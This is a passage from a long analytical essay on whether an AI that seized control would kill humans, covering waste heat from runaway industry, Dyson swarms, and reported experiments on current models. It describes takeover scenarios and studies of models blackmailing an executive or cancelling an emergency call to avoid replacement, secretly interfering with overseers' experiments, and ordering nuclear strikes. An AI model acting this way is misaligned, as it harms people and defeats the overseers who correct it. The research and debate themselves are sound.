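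The middle stage is the dangerous one, and it might last only months. A participant in the discussion observed that an AI concerned mainly with the very long run could spend half its resources on human welfare for several months and lose very little. It could certainly maintain heavy surveillance until it was secure. But it also has an enormous amount to lose, so V is larger and the threshold (C − R)/V is lower. Caring about the long run makes it more willing to spend resources on guards but less willing to risk their failure. If killing were clearly safer, its concern about that risk would probably outweigh its willingness to keep guards.

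Christiano made a similar distinction between weak and more advanced AIs in his comment on Soares's post. He worried about killings by weak AIs, but thought that even a moderately advanced AI civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to well below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. If he is right, Soares's argument applies best to AIs much weaker than the superintelligence Soares had in mind. Whether people survived a superintelligence would depend mainly on whether they were in the way of what it builds.

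## Deaths as a side effect of industrial growth

An AI with secure control would probably keep building factories, power plants and data centres, because more of them would help with almost any large goal. Enough building could kill people even if the AI never planned to. Factories and mines could take the land that feeds people, heat and pollution could ruin the climate, and solar collectors in space could block sunlight.

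People would die in these ways even if their bodies were useless to the AI, and their bodies are nearly useless as fuel. A human body holds roughly 700 million joules of chemical energy, mostly in fat, so all 8 billion people hold about as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth in half a minute. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares recalled that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy it receives from the sun in a day. That seems roughly right for land, but burning every living thing on Earth would still yield only as much energy as the planet receives from the sun in a day or so. Christiano called this a rounding error compared with the time an AI could save by growing as fast as possible and wrecking the human habitat.

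### Doubling and waste heat

People now consume most of what the economy produces, and extra factories are of little use without workers. Once robots can do all the work, factories can build robots and more factories, which build still more. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) used US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to calculate how fast such an economy could copy itself. Its output could double about every year, even without new technology. Binder expects slower growth at first, with electricity generation taking about four years to double and another two to double again.

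In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) also estimate that robots could at first double in number about once a year. They expect the pace to rise as robots become easier to make, until a doubling takes days or weeks. They base this partly on animals, since rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. This shows that animals can reproduce this fast, but a chip factory is very different to copy. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note.

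Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, and half of the final amount arrives in the last doubling. This matters for the climate because nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate how much that heat would warm a planet. Human energy use now releases about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, while the Earth absorbs about 238 watts per square metre of sunlight. In their model, waste heat of Q watts per square metre eventually warms the Earth, in degrees Celsius, by

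**ΔT = 288 × [(1 + Q/238)^¼ − 1]**

The number 288 is the Earth's average surface temperature in kelvins, which count up from absolute zero. The formula uses a fourth root because the heat a planet radiates into space rises with the fourth power of its temperature. If energy use grows in step with output, Q doubles each time the economy does.

| Doublings from today | Energy use compared with today | Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Eventual warming |
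| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.01 °C |
| 5 | 32 | 1.3 | 0.4 °C |
| 8 | 256 | 10 | 3 °C |
| 9 | 512 | 20 | 6 °C |
| 10 | 1,024 | 41 | 12 °C |
| 12 | 4,096 | 164 | 40 °C |

Balbi and Lingam take their danger levels from earlier research. About 6 °C of rapid warming might collapse biodiversity worldwide, and 12 °C could make large parts of the Earth too hot for people. The planet could begin to lose its water at roughly 42 °C. Ten doublings take 350 years at 2% growth a year, about the average since 1800, but only 14 years with Binder's slow start and yearly doublings after that.

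The model treats the Earth as a single point and gives the temperature at which the planet would eventually settle, though the oceans would delay the warming. It also leaves out any further greenhouse gas emissions. The greenhouse gases people have already added trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times today's waste heat, so an AI that burned a lot of coal and gas would do serious damage much earlier than the table implies. Binder estimates that, at today's production costs, an automated economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. An indifferent AI would accept this slower growth only if a hotter climate harmed its own machines.

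Solar panels heat the planet less than nuclear or fossil energy does, because much of the sunlight they catch would have warmed the ground anyway. In Balbi and Lingam's model, perfectly black panels add about 30% as much heat, which postpones the problem by less than two doublings. But even if the panels turned 20% of the sunlight above the atmosphere into electricity, they would need an area equal to about half the land on Earth after eight doublings and all of it after nine. So an AI that relied on solar power might take people's farmland before it overheated them.

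Discussions of this subject often mention boiling oceans. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, another page of their book's online companion, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI might use the oceans as coolant for its computers. Boiling them away would take about as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun in 600 years. Heat and hunger would kill people long before the water was gone.

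### Factories that break no law

An AI might cause mass deaths without first taking over. Matthew Barnett, commenting on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, argued that seizing the world by force has drawbacks, which an AI could avoid by getting rich through trade and compromise. Another participant replied that lawful growth could be just as deadly. In their example, AIs bribe politicians to legalise heat pollution from self-replicating factories. The factories run on nuclear fusion, spread across the sea floor and boil the oceans, killing everyone except the bribed politicians, whom the AIs protect.

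Barnett said he would call this violent and unlawful, unless bribery was legal and nobody tried to stop the AIs. The other participant offered to replace the bribes with legal lobbying, and pointed out that people don't usually call coal companies violent even though their emissions contribute to floods.

They were partly arguing about words, but the example shows a gap in the argument that an AI would show restraint. An attack is unattractive to an AI in large part because it would provoke resistance, and an AI that has a permit for each factory avoids most of that resistance.

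Governments could have strong reasons to grant the permits. Binder argues that a state that bans the robots will lose the business to its neighbours, and that a country with a two-year head start in an economy that doubles yearly will have four times the production, and therefore many more weapons. Governments might also notice the danger late. In the table, warming from waste heat rises from 3 °C to 12 °C in only two doublings. A government that waited for obvious harm could have about two years to shut down industries it had come to depend on.

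On the other hand, the heating would be predictable. Any government can repeat Balbi and Lingam's calculation, and satellites can measure a planet's heat. Countries could therefore agree on a limit well in advance, though they would have to do so while the heat was still harmless and against the advice of AIs that were making them rich.

### Collectors around the Sun

The Sun is the largest nearby source of energy beyond the Earth. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilisation might capture nearly all of its star's light by surrounding the star with collectors, now called a Dyson sphere or Dyson swarm.

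Soares expected the Earth to freeze if an AI built solar collectors between it and the Sun, but that depends on what the AI does with the energy. Machines that run on sunlight have to get rid of heat. If the collectors radiated that heat in all directions, the Earth would stay warm but receive almost no visible light, so crops would fail even without a freeze. In the companion page, Yudkowsky and Soares raise the opposite danger, that infrared radiation from the collectors would cook the Earth unless the AI aimed it carefully.

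*The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) examines Dyson spheres made of ordinary silicon solar cells. Shaikh's *Kardashev's Curse?* cites this work for the figure that a complete swarm near Earth's orbit would warm the planet by 140 °C. Only a sphere that extended beyond Earth's orbit could let life continue here while keeping the cells cool enough to work well. Peters found that a partial sphere at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun could capture 4% of the Sun's power and warm the Earth by less than 3 °C. According to pv magazine, it would cover 22% of a full sphere at that distance and require 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, nearly twice the mass of the Moon.

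So an AI could collect an immense amount of energy without making the Earth uninhabitable. But sunlight at that distance is about 4.5 times weaker than at Earth, so the same power would require proportionally more collector area. An AI that was short of silicon and could keep its solar cells cool would do better to build closer to the Sun.

The AI could also leave a gap in its solar collectors to let sunlight reach the Earth. Collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than the Earth does, so the gap would drift out of line unless the AI kept adjusting it. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is probably possible but would take effort.

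### What sparing people would take

The Sun puts out 4 × 10²⁶ watts (Ord 2021, *The Edges of Our Universe*). Eight billion human bodies use 800 gigawatts, or about two parts in 10¹⁵ of that. Growing their food with electric light might take a hundred times as much, or two parts in 10¹³. All the sunlight that reaches the Earth is about one part in 2 billion of the Sun's output, or some 250,000 times what human bodies use.

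Early in its expansion, an AI would have much less energy to spare. The same 800 gigawatts is about 4% of the energy people use today, and growing food indoors for everyone would take several times today's total. People on an undamaged Earth don't need the AI to supply this energy, because sunlight already grows their food. But keeping them alive at that stage would slow the AI's expansion, since it would have to leave enough farmland alone and keep the planet cool.

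Greenblatt, in the Redwood Research notes, considers this delay the main downside of keeping people alive. He thinks it would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth livable would take closer to a month than a year, though he thought people who expect very sudden AI progress should estimate hours or days.

These are guesses, and they depend on how fast industry doubles. Suppose that sparing people means stopping industrial growth on Earth after eight doublings instead of twelve. The AI then starts expanding into space with one-sixteenth as much industry, which puts its space industry four doublings behind. That delay is four years if a doubling takes a year, and four weeks if it takes a week. Greenblatt's figure of a month therefore fits the fast growth that Davidson and Hadshar expect at a late stage, while Binder's yearly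 doublings imply a delay several times longer than Greenblatt's upper figure.

Even a four-year delay would lose the AI very little in the long run. As the universe expands, distant galaxies move out of reach, even for something travelling at the speed of light. Ord calculates that each year about 3 of the 20 billion galaxies now within reach become unreachable, and the reachable volume shrinks by about one part in 5 billion.

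| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost |
| --- | --- |
| Two days | About one trillionth |
| One month | One part in 60 billion |
| One year | One part in 5 billion |
| Four years | One part in 1.25 billion |
| Five years | One billionth |

The table supports Greenblatt's claim that the delay would lose the AI well under a billionth of reachable resources, provided it lasts no more than about a year. Christiano's range for what an AI would gain by killing people, from a trillionth to a billionth, corresponds to delays of two days to five years.

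It also explains why delay would matter more to such an AI than giving up Earth's sunlight. Ord estimates the power of all the stars within reach at about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. The sunlight that falls on Earth is about five parts in 10³⁰ of that, so an AI with plans for the whole reachable universe would lose about three billion billion times more by waiting a month than by leaving Earth its sunlight.

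A month's delay puts billions of stars out of reach, but Ord argued in *The precipice* (2020) that the fraction lost matters, rather than the absolute number, so humanity has no need for a "grand strategy of haste". Waiting a year would be worthwhile if it improved a civilisation's chance of success by more than one part in 5 billion. An AI that reasoned in expected values could apply the same test to its own plans.

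### Shelters, a preserved Earth and uploads

Greenblatt compares three ways an AI could keep people alive, not all of which preserve the Earth. The AI could limit its growth to preserve the Earth, or ruin the Earth and keep people in shelters. It could also upload people by scanning their brains and running them as software, though nobody knows how to do this today.

| Option | Greenblatt's estimate of what the AI gives up | What happens to people |
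| --- | --- | --- |
| Preserve the Earth | Probably less than a billionth of resources | They keep their bodies and their world |
| Build shelters | Less than preserving the Earth, with a delay of probably under a month | They keep their bodies but lose the world outside |
| Upload everyone | Perhaps a trillionth, possibly less | They lose their bodies |

Greenblatt counts uploading as death unless the person would accept it on reflection. If an AI uploaded people because that took the fewest resources, it could kill nearly everyone by his definition while recording them all as saved.

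Sheltering people would be harder than the energy requirements suggest. The AI would have to build housing, farms and cooling systems for billions of people before the climate became unlivable. If it began late, it might save only a small part of the population. An AI that had a reason to preserve the human species, but not each person, could stop after sheltering a few thousand people, which would prevent extinction but let almost everyone die.

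### Why a low price is not enough

A wholly indifferent AI with secure control would not give up anything, however small, to spare people unless it got something in return. Soares points out that although the Sun has vastly more energy than the biosphere, such an AI could take both, and would do so as long as the biosphere yielded more energy than it took to harvest.

The size of the universe therefore doesn't give the AI enough reason to spare people, but it does mean that a very small benefit would be enough. If sparing people delays the AI by a month, any benefit worth more than one part in 60 billion of its resources would lead it to spare them, whether the benefit came from trade, curiosity, caution or something else.

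This argument also assumes that the AI wants to keep growing. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky considers an AI that escapes into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothers no one. He writes that OpenAI would call it a failure and build another, because companies train AIs to work hard on difficult problems. He also argues that a lazy AI might build a successor that wasn't lazy, since that could be the easiest way to get what it wanted.

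The argument about companies is good evidence that some AIs will be persistent, but weaker evidence that they will want galaxies, because an AI can work tirelessly on its current task without planning beyond it. But if several AIs hold power and even one wants unlimited growth, Greenblatt expects a fast expansion unless the others coordinate to prevent it or fight the AI that starts it.

### Impatience

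The tiny fractions above apply to a patient AI, one that values a galaxy it reaches in a billion years as much as one it reaches sooner. An impatient AI values later resources less, so even a short delay can mean a large loss.

Suppose an AI discounts the future by 5% a year, as an ordinary company might. A month's delay would then lower the value of everything it will ever get by about 0.4%, which is 250 million times the share of the universe that the delay puts out of reach. For the AI to accept that delay, sparing people would have to be worth at least 0.4% of all it hoped to gain, so a benefit of one part in 60 billion would no longer be enough to save anyone.

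Greenblatt's warning about impatience applies to AIs that would lose much more than a millionth of what they value from a month's delay. A discount rate of only about 0.001% a year is enough to bring the loss to about a millionth. An AI with that rate would be extraordinarily patient by human standards, yet a small motivation to spare people might already be too weak to stop it from killing them.

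He replies that impatient AIs are less likely to take over, because they care less about the distant rewards of control and have more reason to accept a deal that benefits them now. This argument holds for very impatient AIs. If a takeover needs ten years and the AI discounts the future by 50% a year, it values control at the end only about a thousandth as much as control now. At 5% a year, control keeps about 60% of its value. An AI like that could spend a decade taking over and still be too impatient to slow down for a month afterwards.

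Some goals have a similar effect without any discounting. Christiano gives the example of an AI that wants to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre. Distant galaxies would not make up for the land that people occupied, so sparing people could mean giving up a large share of everything this AI wanted.

### Rivalry between AIs

Competition can make even a patient AI hurry. Christiano pointed out that going a couple of days faster gains a society almost nothing but can give one member a much larger share. He considered conflict between powerful AIs the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover, because the AIs might need to grow quickly or seize people's resources to win.

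The value of a few days depends on how fast industry doubles. If two AIs start equal and one gets ahead by a time t, its industry is larger by a factor of

**2^(t / doubling time)**

| Doubling time | Advantage from three days | Advantage from one month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One year | 1.006 times as large | 1.06 times as large |
| One month | 1.07 times | 2 times |
| One week | 1.35 times | About 20 times |

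With Binder's yearly doublings, an AI that spent an extra month protecting people would be about 6% smaller than its rival. That could matter in a close war, but the AI might compensate with better strategy. With weekly doublings, the rival would be about twenty times as large, and the AI that had waited would probably lose everything. The rivalry argument is therefore strongest if growth becomes as fast as Davidson and Hadshar think possible.

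When an AI has rivals, the decision rule counts delay under ΔP instead of R. An unopposed AI that waited a month would lose one part in 60 billion of the galaxies it could otherwise reach, but an AI with rivals could lose control. If the delay lowered its chance of winning by even one percentage point, the expected loss would be 600 million times larger than the loss from waiting a month unopposed.

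The rivals would lose very little by slowing down together, because each would keep its relative position and together they would give up only a minute part of the universe. They would still need to trust one another, and the same problems with promises and shifting power that hinder peace between AIs and people would arise. But large factories and waste heat are hard to hide, so a limit on growth may be easier to check than a promise about what an AI will do with its software.

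Without such a limit, the least careful AI decides what happens to the climate. One AI might avoid heating the planet because it still needs human workers, but this does little good if another AI's factories heat it anyway. Each AI also gets all the benefit of its own growth, while everyone shares the harm from the heat. A war between AIs could kill people even sooner, because attacks on power stations would cut off the electricity that hospitals and water pumps depend on.

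Soares did not expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. He suspected that his disagreement with Christiano was about how hard that would be. A short contest would leave less time for factories to ruin the climate, but it would save people only if the winner had some reason to spare them. An AI with even a small motivation to do so could slow down after winning, so the length of the contest matters a great deal to whether people survive. A wholly indifferent AI would kill them later through its own expansion, and a shorter contest would mostly change when they died.

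### Several rogue AIs

A simple formula shows why mass deaths become likelier as rogue AIs multiply, as Greenblatt warned. If each of n AIs independently has a chance p of gaining from an attack such as a pandemic, the chance that at least one of them would gain is

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

With p at 2%, the chance is 18% for ten AIs and 64% for fifty. These figures assume that the AIs are independent, which they would not really be. Fifty copies of one model would probably share its goals and make the same mistakes, so they would add less risk than fifty different systems. But even copies can be in different situations. One might be running safely in a company's data centre while another expects its operators to delete it within days and has little to lose.

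An AI with a rival could have a reason to kill people that a lone AI would not have. Suppose one AI runs its factories with robots and its competitor still depends on human technicians. A pandemic would cripple the competitor and barely affect the first AI. The first AI could then attack its competitor by killing people, even if people posed no threat to either AI.

Mistakes also become more dangerous as the number of AIs grows. Each would have to estimate whether an attack would help it, and some would be too optimistic. If fifty AIs considered the same bad plan and forty-nine rejected it, the remaining one could still release the virus.

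Other AIs might try to prevent this. Any that relied on human workers would have good reason to watch for dangerous rivals and help people defend themselves. But they would have to stop every attack, since a single success might be enough. Greenblatt observes that measures that can't stop an eventual AI takeover could still reduce deaths from earlier failed attempts. For example, faster vaccine production and stocks of protective equipment would help against an engineered disease, whichever AI released it.

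## How present models weigh human deaths in experiments

Nobody can yet experiment on an AI that could take over the world, but researchers have put today's language models into simulations where harming people, or letting them die, would help the model reach a goal.

A model that spares someone in such a test may give human life some weight. It may instead give human life no weight but expect that harming the person would fail or bring punishment. Or it may be playing a role, such as a loyal assistant or a rebellious computer, and doing what that character would do. A single result rarely shows which explanation is correct, but changing one feature of the test at a time can.

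| Change to the test | If the model values lives | If it fears failure or punishment | If it is playing a role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More deaths, same chance of discovery | More restraint | No change | Depends on the character |
| No chance of discovery or punishment | Little change | Much less restraint | Depends on the character |
| New story, same stakes | Little change | Little change | Possibly a large change |

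In a direct test of indifference, the model would believe that nobody would ever find out what it chose, and it would have to give up something very small to save a person. Its choice would then show whether it had even slight concern for people. None of the studies described here combined these two conditions.

### The executive in the server room

*AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) describes the best-known experiment. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave 16 models from several companies the job of email agent at a fictional firm. The models learned from the firm's emails that an executive named Kyle planned to replace them. In one version, Kyle became trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic call for help.

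On average, the models cancelled the call in about 60% of runs. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94% and Claude Opus 4 in 65%, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did. Anthropic designed the scenarios to leave few alternatives to accepting replacement or doing harm, so these figures don't estimate how often a deployed AI would kill someone. But they show that most of these models had no firm rule against letting a person die.

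These results don't show indifference either. An indifferent model that expected no consequences would cancel the call every time. The runs in which models let the call through could reflect concern for Kyle, fear of the consequences or a different understanding of their role. Hatred is easier to rule out, at least as a motive for blackmail, which Anthropic also tested. Models blackmailed Kyle in up to 96% of runs when he threatened to replace them, and never in control runs without that threat.

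The models also blackmailed and killed less often when they suspected they were being tested. They may have been wary of getting caught, or trying to give the answer the examiners seemed to want.

### Harming people to meet a target

*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,440 workplace dilemmas in which a model must choose between meeting its target and avoiding harm. The harm falls on people in some dilemmas and on cheap objects such as furniture in others. The harms to people include minor injuries, illness and eviction, but not death.

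| Model | Avoided harming people | Damaged objects to meet its target | Avoided harming people when told that nothing but the goal mattered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 7% | 98% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 97% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 85% | 1% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 87% | 44% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 13% | 90% |

GPT-4o damaged objects almost every time but often refused to harm people, so its choices depended partly on who or what would be harmed. Claude Sonnet 4 seems the least likely of the models in the table to harm people, but it avoided damaging furniture nearly as often. Much of its caution seems to be a general tendency to avoid any option that sounds harmful.

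Every model was more careful when its choice would harm 15% of the people involved instead of 5%. An indifferent AI with nothing to fear would ignore that difference. The dilemmas describe the harm as hard to trace, which makes fear of punishment a weaker explanation for the extra care. But harm to three times as many people is presumably easier to notice, and Simhi and colleagues found responses that mentioned a fear of exposure.

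The experiments also varied how much the models would give up by choosing the harmless option, setting the benefit of the harmful one at either 10% or 50%. This made little difference to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but the other models did more harm when the benefit was larger. The models rated the harms much as people did, so ignorance doesn't explain these choices. The most worrying result is in the last column, where a short instruction removed nearly all of Gemini's restraint, so whatever weight it gave to people was easy to override.

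Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, measured that weight more directly in one older open model, Qwen2.5-32B. They had it compare goals with other goals and harms with other harms, which gave each goal an importance score G and each harm a severity score H. The scales run from short delays to life-threatening injuries and 100 deaths. They then combined 14 goals and 18 harms into 252 dilemmas and fitted the formula

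**D ≈ a + bG − cH**

D is the log-odds of the harmful choice, so zero means an even chance, and a, b and c are constants. The formula explained 56% of the variation in dilemmas that Jaipersaud and Creager had left out of the fit. Harm severity alone explained 30%, and goal importance alone 23%. If a model were indifferent to humans and did not act to avoid consequences for itself, c would be zero. In this experiment c was clearly not zero, although the model still took the harmful action almost every time in 135 of the 252 dilemmas. Jaipersaud and Creager did not vary the chance of discovery, so c may partly measure an expectation that worse harms bring worse punishment.

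The way they presented a dilemma also had a large effect. Putting it inside a fictional scenario lowered D by about 7.5, which turns an even chance of a harmful choice into roughly 1 in 1,900. Asking the model to act through a software tool instead of describing its action raised the rate of harm from 48% to 74%. When the model had to find the facts in a simulated mailbox, the rate fell to 3%, but mostly because 84% of runs never reached a decision. A low rate of harm in a complicated test may therefore mean only that the model didn't reach the choice.

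### When nobody is likely to find out

The chance of discovery matters most for judging whether a model's restraint is strategic, but the evidence on it is the least clear. *The PacifAIst Benchmark* (Herrador Muñoz, 2025) tested eight models on 700 multiple-choice dilemmas. In one, an explosion will injure workers unless the model destroys its own servers. GPT-5 chose the option that protected people least often, in 79% of cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it most often, in 90%.

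In *ConflictBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) turned dilemmas of this kind into 150 multi-turn simulations, and the models' ranking reversed. GPT-5 put people first in 76% of runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 46%. GPT-5 also judged the runs, but it still did better than Gemini when Zhao and colleagues counted only how the simulations ended.

Gemini put people first in 75% of simulations where its own survival conflicted with their immediate safety, but in only 12% of those where it could deceive its overseers to avoid replacement. Zhao and colleagues connect the drop to the low risk that anyone would detect the deception. The deception simulations also lack the immediate danger to people, so the drop doesn't establish that the model's restraint is strategic. A cleaner comparison would keep people in danger and change only whether anyone could learn what the model had done.

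*From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) comes closer, with a design that separately varies the severity of the harm, the chance that the system blocks a harmful action, and the pressure of accountability.

The evidence that some models consider the risk of failure is better when nobody's life is at stake. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put newer models in a simulated AI company whose team had decided to run an experiment that the model objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. In one run, it interfered secretly after writing that cancelling the job openly would alert the team, who would probably restart the job. Ten other models never interfered secretly in 200 runs. The researchers were searching for failures, so the rates are not typical, and a model's written reasoning may not show why it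 acted.

Punishment doesn't always deter AI agents, though. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society in which one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. Its profile included an instruction to create conflict, and it interpreted each report against it as more conflict, not as something to avoid. This is only one agent, but its assigned role predicted its behaviour much better than the penalties did.

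### Simulated nuclear crises

In war games, the imagined death toll rises to millions. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented nations and found that most of the models escalated conflicts, in rare cases to nuclear war. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a later experiment with 12 newer models, in which some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and stronger reasoning did not prevent this.

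In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both leaders announced an intention and privately chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model made a concession. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action that the simulation's random accidents escalated to all-out war.

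GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in all of its games with a deadline, where holding back could mean certain defeat. Payne suggests that its training made it reluctant to escalate but didn't rule escalation out. He adds that the games with deadlines also had different plots, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. Even under pressure, GPT-5.2 tried to keep its strikes away from cities. That may show some concern for civilians, but a leader who cared nothing for them might do the same to avoid retaliation.

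*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as advisers to a state, choosing from a list of actions, and they looked far more restrained than in Payne's games. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers about escalation, and threatening to use them in 8% to 22%. These are rates per answer, whereas Payne counted how many games included nuclear use, and his games lasted about 16 turns on average. But a model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each of 16 independent turns would use them in about 28% of games, and GPT-5.2, which took part in both studies, used them in 64% of Payne's.

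Models may behave differently when they play a leader under attack than when they advise one, though the studies differ in other ways too. Jensen and colleagues also found that models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when the state was North Korea and 10% when it was the United States, in otherwise identical situations. Some of that difference may be sensible, since real states have different nuclear policies. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommend nuclear strikes far less often when they reason in Japanese. This is harder to explain, because the language changes neither the number of deaths nor the chance of retaliation.

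Claude Sonnet 4's results across studies are also hard to explain by a fixed weight on human life. It avoided fairly minor harms to people in 96% of the ManagerBench dilemmas, but used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games against the other leaders in Payne's study and a copy of itself.

### Stories about rebellious machines

Anthropic offers a version of the role-playing explanation, according to The Jerusalem Post. It argues that models trained on science fiction, in which AIs often rebel when people try to switch them off, may repeat the pattern. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) similarly argues that what people write about AI can become self-fulfilling once models learn from it.

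Anthropic responded by changing its training data and adding material that explains the principles behind good behaviour. Lynch and colleagues say the company has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. That progress fits the idea that the models had learned a bad role, but the new material may also have taught them to give more weight to people.

A model that was only role-playing a murder would still kill a real person if it controlled a real emergency line. But role-playing would make its behaviour depend heavily on which story its situation resembled, and stories about an AI with a chance to seize power are very familiar.

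### Erratic models

Levin doubts that a rogue AI would weigh its options carefully, and this doubt would apply even to a model with no concern for people. He gives the example of a physics experiment whose result upsets an AI's understanding of the world so much that the AI starts killing people. The decision rule would not predict this, because the AI would not be comparing the value of its plans.

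Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, offer a way to measure how erratic a model's failures are. They split its errors into a consistent part, which repeats every time, and a part that varies between runs of the same task. A simple version of their method works for the server room. If the right action is never to cancel the call, and a model cancels it in a share p of identical runs, its average squared error is

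**p = p² + p(1 − p)**

The consistent part of the error is p² and the rest is variation, so variation's share is 1 − p. That share is 35% for Claude Opus 4 and 6% for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 cancelled the alert almost every time, and in one run it justified this by saying that cancelling would keep it in operation.

Other results favour Levin. Jensen and colleagues asked a model each escalation question five times, and it gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers to 24% of the questions. Hägele and colleagues tested models on tasks that included science questions and programming, and found that errors became less consistent the longer the models reasoned. Hägele's team expects future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

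The reply to Levin is that training for capability should make later systems more consistent. Companies want AIs that can finish long projects, and an AI that kept changing its aims would rarely finish one. A takeover would also be a very long project. Hägele and colleagues found that larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions, which partly supports this reply. On the hardest questions, larger models' errors were no more consistent, and sometimes less so, though this trend was noisy. Tasks that are hard today may be easy for later models, but taking over the world would presumably remain among the hardest.

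The reply is more convincing about AIs that succeed in taking over than about those that only try. An AI too erratic to govern the world might still release a virus. If it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing a disastrous plan on each of 1,000 independent occasions, it would have a 63% chance of doing so at least once, even if the plan was against its own interests every time.

### From test models to an AI that could take control

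None of these models faced a real opportunity to take power, and later training may change how much weight their successors give to people. The results do suggest that many present models are not completely indifferent to people, because the severity of harm affects their choices. But their concern is unreliable, and nobody has shown that it would persist if they had nothing to fear from humans.

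Good behaviour in tests is especially hard to interpret in a more capable AI. One that obeyed only to win trust, like Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, would presumably pass a test like the one in the server room. Bad behaviour is somewhat more informative, since an AI hiding its intentions would avoid it, though the AI might still be playing a role.

The stakes in these experiments also differ greatly from those after a takeover. In the server room, a model must accept its own replacement to save one person, while an AI in secure control might be able to save billions by giving up a billionth of its resources. A model that lets the person die could still care enough about people to make the smaller sacrifice, and none of these experiments measures concern that small.

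## Small reasons to keep people alive, and the death estimates that rest on them

Even a wholly indifferent AI with secure control would briefly delay its expansion if sparing people brought it something worth more than the delay. Human labour probably wouldn't qualify by then because, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, people would only slow a superintelligence down. But the AI might still spare people to study them, to sell them, or in case somebody more powerful is watching.

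### People as objects of study

Humans are the only species known to have built an AI, so an AI that expects to meet aliens could study people for clues about how other civilisations develop and what sort of AIs they tend to build. In one online debate, a participant thought it might take billions of years to learn everything people could teach on this subject. Another replied that this would not be enough to keep people alive, because studying them would have to be a better use of resources than anything else the AI could think of, and other AIs might be more varied and therefore more informative.

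Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would find people interesting. They point out in *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?* that chess programs win without the dedication that drives human players, and they expect a superintelligence to do research without anything like curiosity. If it did value fascination, they think it could find better sources of it than people.

That is a good reply to the hope that an AI would enjoy having people around. It is a weaker reply to the argument that an AI would keep people alive out of caution, because an AI cannot be sure what it will one day need to know, and it can't recover a brain it has burned for fuel. But a few thousand people and a large archive would preserve most of what there is to learn, so caution might prevent extinction without preventing the deaths of nearly everyone.

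### Selling people to other civilisations

An AI that spreads through space for billions of years may meet aliens, or AIs that aliens built. If any of them cared what had happened to humanity, they might reward the AI for having kept people alive. That possibility could give the AI a reason to keep people alive even if it didn't care about them.

Suppose the AI sees a 1% chance of meeting a buyer who would pay the equivalent of a hundred-millionth of everything it owns. The expected payment is one part in 10 billion. A patient AI would lose about one part in 60 billion by delaying its expansion for a month, so it would expect to get back six times what it gave up.

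In comments on the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt says that trade accounts for perhaps 60% of his hope that AIs would have a small motivation to spare people, and slight concern for people accounts for the other 40%. He thinks it very likely that some powerful beings somewhere care about the survival of species like humans, and only a few of them would need to trade for it. One reader put the chance that trade with aliens would save people at only 5% to 10%. The reader argued that the aliens would have to be kind in a very specific way, minding the loss of humans even if a trillion other happy beings existed elsewhere.

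Soares finds it plausible that an AI would save people's brain-states and sell them to aliens, though he expects most versions of the sale to involve a step that most people would call death. In *But why would the AI kill us?* he explained that people who ask this question are usually wondering why an AI wouldn't leave them alone, not whether aliens might buy them.

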